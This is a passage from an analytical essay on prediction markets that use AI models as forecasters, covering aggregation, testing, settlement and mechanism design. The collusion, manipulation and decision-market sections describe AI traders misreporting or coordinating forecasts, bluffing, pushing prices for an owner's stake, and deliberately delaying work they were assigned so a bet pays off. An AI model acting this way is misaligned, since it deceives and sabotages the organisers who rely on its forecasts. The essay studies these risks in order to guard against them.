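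The variance calculation gives a rule of thumb for how weak a second model can be and still be worth averaging with the first. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, a plain average of the two is more accurate than the first model alone as long as the second's expected squared error is less than about 1.9 times the first's. With a correlation of 0.7, the limit is about 1.4 times.

Aitchison and colleagues applied this thinking to 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. With five models and five forecasts per question, they tried all 101 combinations that took at most three forecasts from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

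They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts differed most from the others'. The size of these gaps is uncertain, because they come from 113 questions and have no margins of error. An organiser can still apply the method to a market by rerunning test questions without each model.

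The weight each model gets matters, as well as which models are included. Suppose the hospital group's five models are equally accurate. Four rely on the same news, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the fifth model's errors are unrelated to theirs. A plain average of the five is worth 1.7 independent forecasters. Adding another model that relies on the same news lowers that to 1.6, because it reduces the weight of the one model that differs. With the original five models, if the fifth has 46 per cent of the weight and the other four share the rest, the combination is worth 2.2 independent forecasters. In a market, the group can move the weights in this direction by giving similar models a shared budget.

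### A test with known answers

Before relying on a market, the organiser should run it on questions where the organiser knows what the models should conclude. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write questions with planted evidence, and calculate the probability that all the evidence together justifies.
2. Ask each model for a private forecast based on its own evidence, before it sees any price.
3. Run the market. Before each trade, show the model the price and the history of trades, and ask for a second private forecast.
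4. Compare the closing price with the full-information answer, the plain average of the first forecasts, the best single model and the opening price.
5. Give all the models the same evidence on a separate set of questions, and estimate how strongly their errors correlate.

For the first step, the hospital group could ask about invented drugs and give each model a news item or a registry entry. As in the earlier example, one favourable item could justify a probability of 0.80 and two independent ones 0.94. Other questions should use evidence that matters only in combination, like the trial data and the factory inspection. For a third type, the group should give several models the same news item. The right answer then stays at 0.80, and a price of 0.94 shows that the models have counted the item twice. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026)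 uses another design, in which each of ten GPT-5.2 traders privately learns how many successes it has observed in a series of random draws.

Private forecasts show where a failure occurs. In the transcript above, the first trader had the right belief but placed the wrong order. If a model doesn't use an informative price in its second forecast, it has failed to learn from the other traders. The organiser should collect these forecasts from a separate copy of the model, given the same evidence, so that asking for a forecast doesn't change how the model trades.

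The comparisons in the fourth step use the Brier penalty, which on average exceeds its minimum by the squared distance between the forecast and the correct probability. Suppose two models each forecast 0.80 privately, the full-information answer is 0.94 and the market closes at 0.90. The excess penalty is about 0.020 for the average forecast and 0.002 for the price, so the market has removed about nine tenths of the excess. The organiser should add up these penalties over all the questions and look at the worst ones, because so many extreme errors were hidden by the medians in Galanis's results. It should choose the best single model using results from an earlier batch of questions, not in hindsight.

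Planted evidence also gives a better measure of the correlation between models' errors, because forecasts can be compared with the correct probabilities instead of the outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions, with each error measured as the forecast minus the outcome, 0 or 1. But when an unlikely event happens, even excellent forecasters all miss in the same direction. Suppose that every event has a true probability of 0.2 or 0.8, and that two models forecast these probabilities with independent errors of typically 0.1. The correlation between their errors would be 0.94 if measured against outcomes, but zero if measured against the correct probabilities.

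The organiser can estimate the uncertainty in the effective number as Kohli did, by drawing many random samples of the questions, allowing repeats, and recalculating the number for each sample. It should also check the correlation between each pair of models, because an average of 0.4 could mean five moderately similar models or four near-copies and one outsider, and these call for different budgets.

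To compare a market fairly with an average or a debate, the organiser has to keep everything else the same. Otherwise, an apparent advantage might come from one arrangement giving its agents more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents while holding the model, tools, prompt template and length limit fixed. On 100 Polymarket questions, no difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Planted questions need smaller samples because the organiser can score each price against the correct probability, which removes the luck of the outcome.

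The test results suggest what to change.

| Test result | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Second forecasts barely respond to informative prices | Models don't learn from one another's trades | Add contracts on the separate pieces of evidence |
| Prices after trades differ from second forecasts | Models place the wrong orders, or trade strategically | Have a program turn forecasts into orders |
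| Price is too extreme when evidence overlaps | Models count shared evidence twice | Show which sources each earlier trade used |
| Errors correlate strongly on the same evidence | Models are too similar | Replace copies with models from other families |
| Price is no better than the plain average | The market adds nothing on these questions | Publish the average |

Planted questions don't show whether a model can find good evidence for itself, so the group also needs a trial on real questions that settled after the models' training ended. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the Metaculus questions as probable leaks because all three models gave the right answer with near certainty. The group should repeat the planted test whenever a developer replaces a model, since the pattern of failures in Galanis's markets changed within three months.

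## Guarding against collusion, outside stakes and forecasts that change the outcome

So far, we have assumed that each model trades on its own behalf, earns nothing outside the market and has no influence on the event. Any of these assumptions can fail when the models come from outside developers.

### Duplicate accounts and coordinated reports

An LMSR's total charge depends only on the starting and ending prices, so a developer gains nothing by splitting a trade among several accounts. Extra accounts do help if each comes with its own budget or turn, so the organiser should allot budgets and turns per developer.

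Separate payments are easier to exploit, and not only because the organiser may pay five copies for the same insight. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that under the common scoring rules, a group whose members disagree can always earn more by coordinating their reports. Suppose the organiser charges two models the Brier penalty, and one believes the probability of approval is 0.60 while the other believes it is 0.80.

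| Reports | Total penalty if approved | Total penalty if refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

If they both report the average, they save 0.02 whatever the regulator decides. A company that passes on forecasts from several models could collect this saving without knowing anything about drugs. It would pay each model what its own forecast would have earned, submit the average in place of each forecast and keep the difference. The organiser would then see identical forecasts and couldn't tell how much the models disagree. This does no harm if the organiser uses only the average and pays by the Brier rule.

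Two models that trade one after the other in an LMSR can't do this. The score for the first model's report cancels out of their total, which then depends only on the price the second model leaves, and no price pays more than another in both outcomes. Chun and Shachter show that the trick works again if an outsider trades before each member of the group and the outsiders ignore the members' reports. With b = 100, the two models would then gain 4.9 whatever the outcome by both moving the price to 0.71. The second condition doesn't hold if the outsiders learn from the price.

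Models can also agree to share what they know, which may help the organiser. If models A and B in the factory example told each other their findings before trading, they could move the price to 0 or 1 at once and divide the full 56.2 between them. The organiser would get the answer sooner and pay no more than before. But a group that includes every model loses nothing by leaving the price uninformative until the last minute, because its total profit depends only on the closing price. A discount on late profits would give it a reason to trade early.

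A group that includes only some of the models is more dangerous, because it can mislead the others. Even if each model has one turn, a developer with two models can have one bluff and the other profit by correcting the price. The organiser can admit one model per developer, or make a developer's models trade consecutively, so that no other model can act on the bluff.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

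Algorithms can coordinate without communicating. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which two algorithms trade a new asset in each period. Both know exactly what the asset will pay at the end of the period. They trade alongside a noise trader, whose orders are random, and investors who buy more when the price is below the asset's usual value. A market maker sees the algorithms' and noise trader's combined orders and sets one price for everyone.

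Each algorithm uses Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. It keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each order size in each situation, usually picks the order with the highest estimate, and sometimes experiments. A situation consists of the last period's price and value, and the current value. The algorithms cannot communicate, and each one learns only from its own profit.

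In a market like this, informed traders earn more if they all trade less. Suppose the asset will pay 6 more than usual, and each unit bought raises the price by 1. Two competing traders buy 4 units between them and make a profit of 2 per unit, or 8 in total. If they cooperate, they buy 3 units and make 3 per unit, or 9 in total. The price then reflects only half of the news instead of two thirds.

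When there was little random trading, the algorithms learned to limit their trading and punish excess. If the price showed that somebody had traded too much, both traded aggressively for about two periods, cutting everyone's profits. On average, they earned about 10 per cent more than competing traders would have, roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could earn. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous period's price from the algorithms, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the threat of punishment had sustained it.

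In noisier markets, the algorithms also earned extra profits, but for a different reason. If a large order happened to coincide with an unfavourable random trade, the algorithm lost money, lowered its estimate of the profit from orders of that size and stopped placing them. It then got no further results that could correct the estimate, even though the loss had been bad luck. Large orders have the most variable profits, so both algorithms ended up placing smaller orders, without any threat of retaliation between them.

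Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. This objection matters less to a market organiser than to a regulator deciding whether anyone broke the law, because the market price is equally uninformative in either case.

Models profit from holding back only when the market maker fills all orders at one price, because a larger order then worsens the price of every unit. An LMSR instead charges for each contract separately as the price moves, so even a cartel of every model in the market would earn most by moving the price all the way to its shared belief. The problem would return if the organiser collected orders for a while and filled them all at a single closing price.

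The learning bias could arise in an LMSR too. If a developer trains a model on its profits from a small number of questions, a few unlucky losses may teach it to stop trading before the price reaches its belief. Dou and colleagues found that this bias grew when the algorithms put more weight on recent results, which suggests training on more questions and giving the latest ones less weight. If several copies of the model share the bias, they won't correct one another.

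These algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that newer algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods in simulations of two firms setting prices. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other firm for one period. No organiser will ask 50,000 questions, but a developer could train its model in a simulated market beforehand.

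Rewarding each copy only for its own trade, the earlier remedy for bluffing, does not rule out collusion either. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes myopic algorithms that reach collusive outcomes without monitoring or intent, because their independent experiments become statistically linked.

Dou and colleagues gave all their algorithms identical settings, which they say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They also say that traders who build on the same underlying model may be in a similar position. This is another reason to invite models from different families. The organiser can also change the group of models from question to question and publish every trade without the name of the model that made it. Later models can still learn from the trades, but it will be hard for them to reward or punish one another.

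### When a model gains from a misleading price

Suppose the drug's maker owns one of the five models and sells more if the hospital group expects approval. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) points out that standard prediction markets leave out the decision a forecast will inform, so they do not deal with forecasters who care about that decision.

A trader who pushes the price in an LMSR from the right probability p to another price r has an expected loss of b × KL(p‖r). The table gives this loss for b = 100 and p = 0.50.

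| Price pushed from 0.50 to | Expected cost | Cash needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 22.3 |
| 0.70 | 8.7 | 51.1 |
| 0.90 | 51.1 | 160.9 |

If nobody corrects the price, a maker that gains more than 51 from a price of 0.90 will profit from pushing it there. Small pushes are far cheaper. If the group places a large order whenever the price is at least 0.55, the maker can secure that order at an expected cost of 0.5. The group would be safer if its order rose gradually with the price, because a small push would then change the order only slightly. Raising b increases the cost of every push in proportion, but it raises the organiser's worst-case loss by the same factor.

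Keeping the price at 0.90 costs the maker more if other models recognize its trades as an attempt to push up the price. Each time one of them returns the price to 0.50, it earns an expected 51.1, and the maker has to pay that amount again to restore 0.90.

*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem in an LMSR with two traders, one of whom has a stake in the price. The result depends on whether the other trader knows about the stake. Suppose the maker's model trades first, from a price of 0.50, and the maker gains 200 times the closing price. The model has seen trial data that put the probability of approval at either 0.80 or 0.20, both equally likely. The second model has no evidence of its own and sets the price to the probability it infers from the first trade.

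If the second model trusted every trade, the maker's model could move the price to 0.80 when the data were bad. This would cost it 83 in the market compared with an honest trade, but gain the maker 0.6 × 200 = 120. The second model therefore can't trust a price of 0.80. When the data are good, however, the maker's model can move the price further, to 0.88. Making the same trade with bad data would cost 122, more than the 120 gain, so the second model can take 0.88 as proof of good data and move the price back to 0.80. The closing price is then correct, and proving that the data were good has cost the maker's model only 2.6. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* identifies many equilibria of this kind, in which a costly trade reveals the information.

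Now suppose only one first trader in ten has such a stake, and the second model can't tell which. A trader without a stake moves the price to 0.80 when its data are good. A trader with a stake and bad data can copy that trade, so the second model allows for this and sets the price to about 0.74. Copying still gains the maker 0.54 × 200 = 108 at a cost of 83, so the market closes at 0.74 when the right price is 0.20. Chen, Gao and their co-authors prove that when the existence of a stake is uncertain and the stake is large enough, the traders cannot establish trust. A declared stake does less harm than a hidden one, so the organiser should require developers to disclose their stakes and should pass the disclosures on to the other models.

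### Whether other traders correct the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In their model, other traders know roughly, but not exactly, what price the manipulator is aiming for. These traders correct for the manipulation they expect, so the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part acts like random trading, which gives informed traders more to gain and so encourages more traders to become informed. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post about the theory on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds that laboratory experiments reported in two papers confirmed its predictions.

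This argument works best in a market that anyone can join. In a market with five invited models, manipulation can't attract new traders. It can only encourage the other four to do more research, and they need enough money to trade on what they find.

Field evidence also suggests that corrections can be slow. Galanis cites an experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shocked prices in 817 markets where humans trade and found effects that were still present 60 days later. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. When someone pushes a price up, later traders partly reverse the change because they think the price is too high, but some of the effect can last if some of those traders treat the higher price as information.

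Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated 100 well-informed bettors and one very rich one, a "whale", that overvalued a contract by 0.1. The whale needed about 40 per cent of all the money to cause a meaningful error. They also derive a simple formula for the price at which such a market settles:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

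When Kelly bettors trade, the price settles at the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. If one of five equally rich models trades as though the probability were 0.90 while the others believe it is 0.50, the price settles at 0.58. If two do so, it settles at 0.66.

The distortion lasted longer when the other bettors were slow to learn. Moderate copying of the market price made little difference, but when bettors relied on the price alone, it recovered slowly and swung back and forth. Well-informed bettors earned more with a whale in the market, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. But the simulation fixed the number of bettors and how much they knew, so it could not show whether those profits attract new information. It also matched buyers with sellers instead of using an automated market maker, and the whale was stubbornly mistaken and had no outside motive.

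Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a manipulator that wants the highest possible price and doesn't care how much it loses. In equilibrium, it pretends to have received one of the strongest pieces of evidence and varies which one. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far the price can change at a time, and budgets have a similar effect. Either limit also restrains an honest model with decisive evidence, so the organiser has to judge whether manipulation or restraining honest models is the greater danger.

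### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose the hospital group runs a market on whether its new ordering software will be ready by June, and one of the trading models is helping to write that software. The price is 0.80, which is right if everyone does their job. With a budget of 50 and b = 100, the model can bet against the software until the price reaches 0.49. If it then delays the work past June, it gains 94.5. The organiser should exclude any model that can affect the event.

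Excluding such models is not enough if the price itself affects the event. Researchers call a forecast that does this a performative prediction. Suppose a supplier's lenders watch a market on whether its new factory will open on time, and lend more readily when the price is high. The probability of opening on time is then

0.3 + 0.5 × closing price

Only a price of 0.60 is accurate, because it leads to a probability of 0.60. The table gives the expected profit of a model that takes the only turn in an LMSR with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50.

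| Model moves the price to | Resulting probability | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 4.0 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 3.8 |

The model does best at 0.82, so it has a reason to overstate the probability, and its forecast helps to bring about the event it bet on. The price of 0.82 illustrates two general results that Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, credits to a 2023 paper by Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson. The first is that proper scoring rules reward a forecaster for making the outcome more predictable. The second is that the forecast that earns the most is usually one the forecaster would no longer believe after announcing it.

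A second turn makes this market less stable. A model that finds the price at 0.82 does best by lowering it to about 0.17, which reduces the factory's chances to 0.38. Under the shared rule, the model earns an expected 33 because its trade makes the earlier price wrong.

The problem disappears if the organiser can keep the price from the people whose decisions affect the event. The drug example is also fairly safe, because a regulator is unlikely to base its decision on a hospital group's market. But an organiser that wants a forecast to guide its own decision has to see the price.

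### Using a market to choose between options

A decision market collects forecasts of what would happen under each option. Suppose a group must choose between two suppliers. It opens a market for each one, with contracts that pay if that supplier delivers on time. It then hires the supplier whose contract has the higher price, settles that market and refunds all trades in the other. Each forecast is conditional on the group hiring that supplier, so it can change the outcome only by changing which supplier the group hires.

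But a model can still profit by changing the group's choice. Hudson describes an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, given here with b = 100 and opening prices of 0.50. A single model knows that the first supplier has a 0.50 chance of delivering on time and the second a 0.25 chance. If it sets both prices honestly, the group hires the first supplier, and the model earns nothing because that price was already right. If it instead lowers the first supplier's price to 0.20 and still sets the second's to 0.25, the group hires the second supplier, and the model earns an expected 13.1 for correcting the second price from 0.50. The group refunds the dishonest trade without testing it, and its chance of an on-time delivery is halved.

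Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when there is a single forecaster and the organiser always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the organiser doesn't have to put a value on each one. In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that the organiser can get the best option by letting the forecaster choose and paying it in proportion to the value of the result. But the organiser must then specify the value of every outcome, which is often difficult.

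Another solution is to choose partly at random. In 2011, Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder showed that an organiser can obtain honest forecasts for every option if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser divides each profit or loss by the probability of choosing that option. If the group hires a supplier with probability 0.05, profits and losses in that supplier's market are multiplied by 20, which on average offsets the small chance of hiring it. The model's expected profit is therefore the sum of its profits in the two markets, whichever supplier its forecasts favour. In the example, honest prices give it an expected profit of 13.1, and the lie about the first supplier would reduce this by 22.3, to an expected loss of 9.2.

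The method requires the group to hire the worse-looking supplier one time in 20, and it raises the group's worst-case loss in that market from 69.3 to 1,386. Choosing that supplier less often reduces the chance of a bad choice but increases the payments further. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices.

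### Paying for the difference between two models' scores

Hudson's own proposal uses competition instead of chance. At least two models forecast the result of every option. The organiser chooses an option and pays each model its score for that option minus the average score of the others, so the payments sum to zero. A model can no longer profit by steering the choice towards a predictable option, because its rivals' scores rise as well.

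The organiser can take the most favourable forecast for each option and pick the option whose forecast is best. Suppose two models both have accurate forecasts of the suppliers' chances, 0.50 and 0.25. If one model reports 0.20 for the first supplier while the other reports 0.50, the group still hires the first supplier, and with logarithmic scores the model that misreported loses an expected 0.22 to its rival. If both report 0.20, the group hires the second supplier and neither model gains anything. Either model could then gain an expected 0.22 by reporting 0.50 instead, so misreporting together is not an equilibrium.

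Hudson proves that with this rule, the organiser chooses the best option in every equilibrium and every model is honest about that option. The models have no reason to lie about the other options, but no strict reason to be honest about them either. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result. If the organiser also wants reliable forecasts for the options it rejects, it can randomise, but only among options it would be willing to take, so it never has to risk a disastrous one.

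The proofs assume that all the models know the same true probabilities, which is a serious limitation because a market is meant to combine evidence that different models hold. Suppose two models both know the first supplier has a 0.60 chance of delivering on time. Model A also knows that the second supplier has a 0.30 chance, while model B believes 0.55. The organiser averages the two forecasts for each supplier, which Hudson's theorems allow when there are two models. If both are honest, the group hires the first supplier and neither model gains. If A reports 0.20 for the first supplier, the averages are 0.40 and 0.425, and the group hires the second. A then expects to beat B by 0.13, because it knows more about that supplier. Models that disagree could also use the coordination trick that Chun and Shachter describe, which works against zero-sum rules as long as somebody outside the group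 bears the loss.

The rule also does not pay for research. Every model's expected score in equilibrium is zero, so the organiser has to add a fixed fee. The organiser could do the research itself and give every model the same evidence, which would bring the models closer to the theorem's assumption.

Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight options and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn how their forecasts affected the choice. Networks trained on their own scores became more accurate about the options they steered the decision-maker towards, but their accuracy across all options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the value of the decisions stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the value of the decisions both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already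 learned, and did so faster when the two competing forecasts came from randomly altered versions of the network, which disagreed slightly, than when they were identical. This result is mildly encouraging for cases where forecasters have slightly different information, but Hudson has not tested the rule on real decisions or with models that hold substantially different evidence.

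## Settling contracts when the outcome is late or cannot be checked

Every honesty result so far assumes that a contract pays according to what actually happened. But a model does best by forecasting whatever decides its payment. If a judge reads the news and rules on whether approval came in time, the model will forecast the ruling.

Suppose the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time, in either direction. A model that gives approval a probability of p then expects the contract to pay with probability

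0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

A model that is 98 per cent sure of approval will leave the price at 0.93, and one that sees a 1 per cent chance will leave it at 0.06. An organiser that knows the judge's error rate can work back from the price to the model's actual forecast. This correction fails if the judge's errors are predictable, for example because it accepts company press releases as proof of approval. The models then have a reason to study the judge, and a model that tends to make the same errors can earn more than one that knows more about drugs.

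### Money tied up for years

A distant settlement date weakens the incentive to trade, even if nobody doubts how the contract will settle. A model that pays 0.50 for a contract it values at 0.60 has an expected gain of 0.10 whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the same money could earn a return elsewhere.

Suppose safe bonds pay 8 per cent over two years. Buying an approval contract at a price π beats the bonds only if the probability of approval, p, is above 1.08π, so a model that believes p is 0.95 stops buying when the price reaches 0.88. It would buy refusal contracts only if the approval price were above 0.954, and it does not trade between those prices. The range extends further below 0.95 than above it because the more expensive contract ties up more money, and this asymmetry pulls prices towards 0.50.

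The organiser can close the gap by paying 1.08 for each winning contract instead of 1. The model then buys until the price reaches 0.95. If the organiser invests its reserve and the money it collects at the same 8 per cent, it doesn't need a larger reserve at the start.

Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest on the current market value of a trader's contracts. Caleb Maresca tested this policy in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, using 400 simulated order-book markets with ten GPT-5.2 traders in each. Each market concerned an event with a true probability of 0.05 or 0.95. Every trader started with $10,000. Half had instructions to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. After ten rounds of trading, they could put their remaining cash in bonds paying 4 per cent a year or in a riskier asset with an expected return of 10 per cent. The four test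 conditions, with 100 markets each, differed only in the time to settlement and whether contracts earned interest at the bond rate.

| Time to settlement | Interest | Average price error | Wealth held in contracts | Gap between buying and selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% | 1.3 points |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 2.7 points |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74.4% | 1.1 points |
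| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% | 2.3 points |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 points to the price error. Interest removed about 83 per cent of that increase. The traders' stated beliefs show that they knew the price was wrong and chose not to correct it.

The increase is much smaller than the 6 points that Maresca's extension of an earlier theory predicted. It is also smaller than the biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points that an earlier study found in markets on distant events on the exchange Intrade. Maresca suggests that some of the apparent bias in real markets arises because traders have less information about distant events, whereas the simulation held the amount of information constant. But Maresca also left out cautious traders, who had rarely traded in a pilot, and including them might produce a larger effect.

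The fall in money committed would do more damage in an LMSR than on an order book. The last price on an order book can be accurate even when traders have committed little money, but an LMSR price moves only as far as the models pay to move it. With b = 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.95 costs 230. If the models cut their spending in the same proportion as Maresca's traders cut their holdings, the price would reach only 0.70.

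If a model can use its balance only in this market, tying it up until a contract settles does no harm. Delay becomes a problem when the model's owner supplies real money or when one budget has to cover many questions. Giving each long-running question a separate budget solves the second problem.

### AI systems as judges

Some outcomes are known on time but open to dispute. Kalshi's staff settle its contracts from sources named in advance and refer unclear cases to a committee. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can post a deposit and propose an outcome. The proposal stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period of between two hours and two days. Challengers dispute about 1.5 per cent of proposals, and holders of UMA's tokens then vote on those.

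An AI judge would be cheaper. Its task is closer to checking facts than to forecasting, because the event has already either happened or not. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B decide 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. All three models received the same documents from a search engine, up to ten per question.

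| Method | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 17.6% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 16.6% |
| Debate between the models | About 24% |
| Unanimous and confident decisions only (47% of questions) | 2.1% |

Always answering "no" would have been wrong 41 per cent of the time. Voting helped little because the models' errors were correlated (0.53 to 0.69). Debate made the results worse, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones. Accuracy exceeded 92 per cent for sports and financial questions but stayed below 67 per cent for questions about cryptocurrencies and companies. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes than these three, so an organiser should test its own judge on settled questions.

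The next table shows where an honest model would leave the price for each error rate it might expect, if errors are equally likely in both directions.

| Probability of the event | Price with 2.1% errors | Price with 16.6% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Judging errors also reduce the reward for research. In an LMSR with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, a model that is certain of the outcome can earn up to 69.3. If the judge is wrong 16.6 per cent of the time, the model's expected profit is at most 24.4.

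Kota proposes settling cases automatically when the judges are unanimous and confident, and sending the rest to people. On these questions, this rule would have settled about 560 contracts, 12 of them wrongly. The organiser should also choose judges from model families that none of the traders belong to, so that traders do not profit from errors they share with the judge.

### Settling against a later forecast

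Some questions have answers that no judge can find. The hospital group might ask whether its new ordering policy prevented shortages, which depends on what would have happened without it. The simplest substitute is to settle each contract at the market's own closing price, but this rewards the last trader for moving the price in either direction. With b = 100, a model that moves the price from 0.50 to 0.90 pays 160.9 for contracts that settle for 197.8.

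*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a market that settles at its own final prices a bubble without fundamental value. It describes one market on scientific replications that settled this way because the replications took longer than expected. The prices had favoured the correct outcome for 75 per cent of the replications, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so this accuracy is not evidence that settling at final prices works.

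Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring each trader's forecast against the forecast of a later trader who has seen more evidence.

1. Each model trades once, after seeing all the earlier forecasts.
2. After each trade, the program closes the market with a small fixed probability.
3. The last forecast becomes the reference. If it is 0.80, each "yes" contract pays 0.80 and each "no" contract pays 0.20.
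4. The last k models receive a flat fee instead of a profit or loss, because too few models traded after them.

The market uses the cost function of an ordinary logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). A model's profit is linear in the reference forecast that settles the contract, so it maximizes its expected profit by moving the price to the reference it expects. If later models trust its trade and report honestly, their evidence may move the forecast up or down, but on average the final forecast will equal the model's own belief. An honest model therefore expects the same profit as it would if the true outcome settled the contract.

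A model can gain by misreporting if its report influences the reference. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with an opening price of 0.50. The first trader's evidence leads it to either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second trader has almost no evidence. Suppose the first trader believes 0.49 and b = 100. If it reports 0.49, the second trader stays close to that price and the first trader earns almost nothing. If it reports 0.99, the second trader believes it, the reference is also about 0.99, and the first trader earns about 64.

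More evidence between a trader and its reference weakens this temptation. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best if at least k later traders have independent evidence, and give a formula for k. If every trader's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of the news and the registry, six later traders are enough. But the formula depends on both the strongest and the weakest evidence a trader might have. If some evidence is right 99 per cent of the time and some only 60 per cent, the formula gives 671. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives a safe number, not the smallest one.

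The hospital group has only five models, too few to supply even six. Suppose it finds enough models to score five on average and pay another six a flat fee. The program then closes the market with probability 1/11 after each trade. A model has a 56 per cent chance that at least six others will trade after it, so its expected reward for research falls by almost half. In the earlier example, b would need to rise from 378 to about 670 to cover a research cost of 2.

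The honesty proof has five conditions.

- The traders are rational and risk neutral, and all of them know this.
- They start from the same probabilities for the outcome and for one another's evidence, and they know this too.
- Different findings lead to different beliefs, so later traders can work out what earlier ones found.
- The traders' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed.
- Every trader's evidence is worth at least some minimum amount, and no finding is decisive.

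Models that share errors break the independence condition, and they do more damage in a self-resolving market than in an ordinary one. Suppose four models put a probability at 0.80 because they trust the same faulty source. A fifth model knows about the fault and puts the probability at 0.30. If the true outcome settled the contract, moving the price from 0.80 to 0.30 would earn the fifth model an expected 58.3 with b = 100. In a self-resolving market where later models trust the faulty source and return the price to 0.80, the same trade loses 53.4, so the fifth model would do better to repeat the error.

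The market also has dishonest equilibria. If every model expects the others to repeat one fixed number, none can gain by departing from it. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that such a market pays nothing to any scored trader except the first, which makes it less attractive to traders than honest trading. But a group that can share its profits can earn more this way. If its first member moves the price from 0.50 to 0.99 and the others leave it there, the group collects 63.7, while an honest market that ended at 0.80 would pay its scored traders about 19 in total.

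The organiser can reduce both dangers by reserving the last k places for models it trusts and supplying those models with good independent evidence. The same design could help when outcomes are late, because it pays traders as soon as trading stops. Srinivasan and colleagues offer proofs but no experiment, and they name empirical tests as the most important next step.

### Paying for evidence as well as forecasts

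Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, use evidence in place of a final forecast. Each model can submit evidence with its trade, a program rates the quality of everything submitted so far, and the LMSR's liquidity parameter b falls as that rating rises. If a model changes the forecast from p to r and lowers b from b₀ to b₁, its expected profit is

b₀ × KL(r‖p) + (b₀ − b₁) × H(r)

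The first term is the usual reward for correcting the price. H(r) is the entropy of the new forecast, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.50 and zero at 0 or 1.

Suppose the price is 0.50, and a model forecasts a probability of 0.80 and submits evidence that lowers b from 100 to 90. Its expected earnings are 19.3 from the forecast and 5.0 from the evidence. It could avoid risk by submitting the same evidence and leaving the price at 0.50, which would earn 6.9 whatever the outcome. At a price of 0.95, the same strategy would earn only 2.0 on average, so evidence earns most when the outcome is uncertain. The organiser's worst-case loss is still that of an ordinary LMSR with the opening value of b. However, lowering b leaves less money for later research, so the organiser has to start with a higher value.

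These payments are simplest when models state probabilities. With contracts, lowering b moves the price even if nobody has changed their forecast, as in the earlier example where a program halved b during trading.

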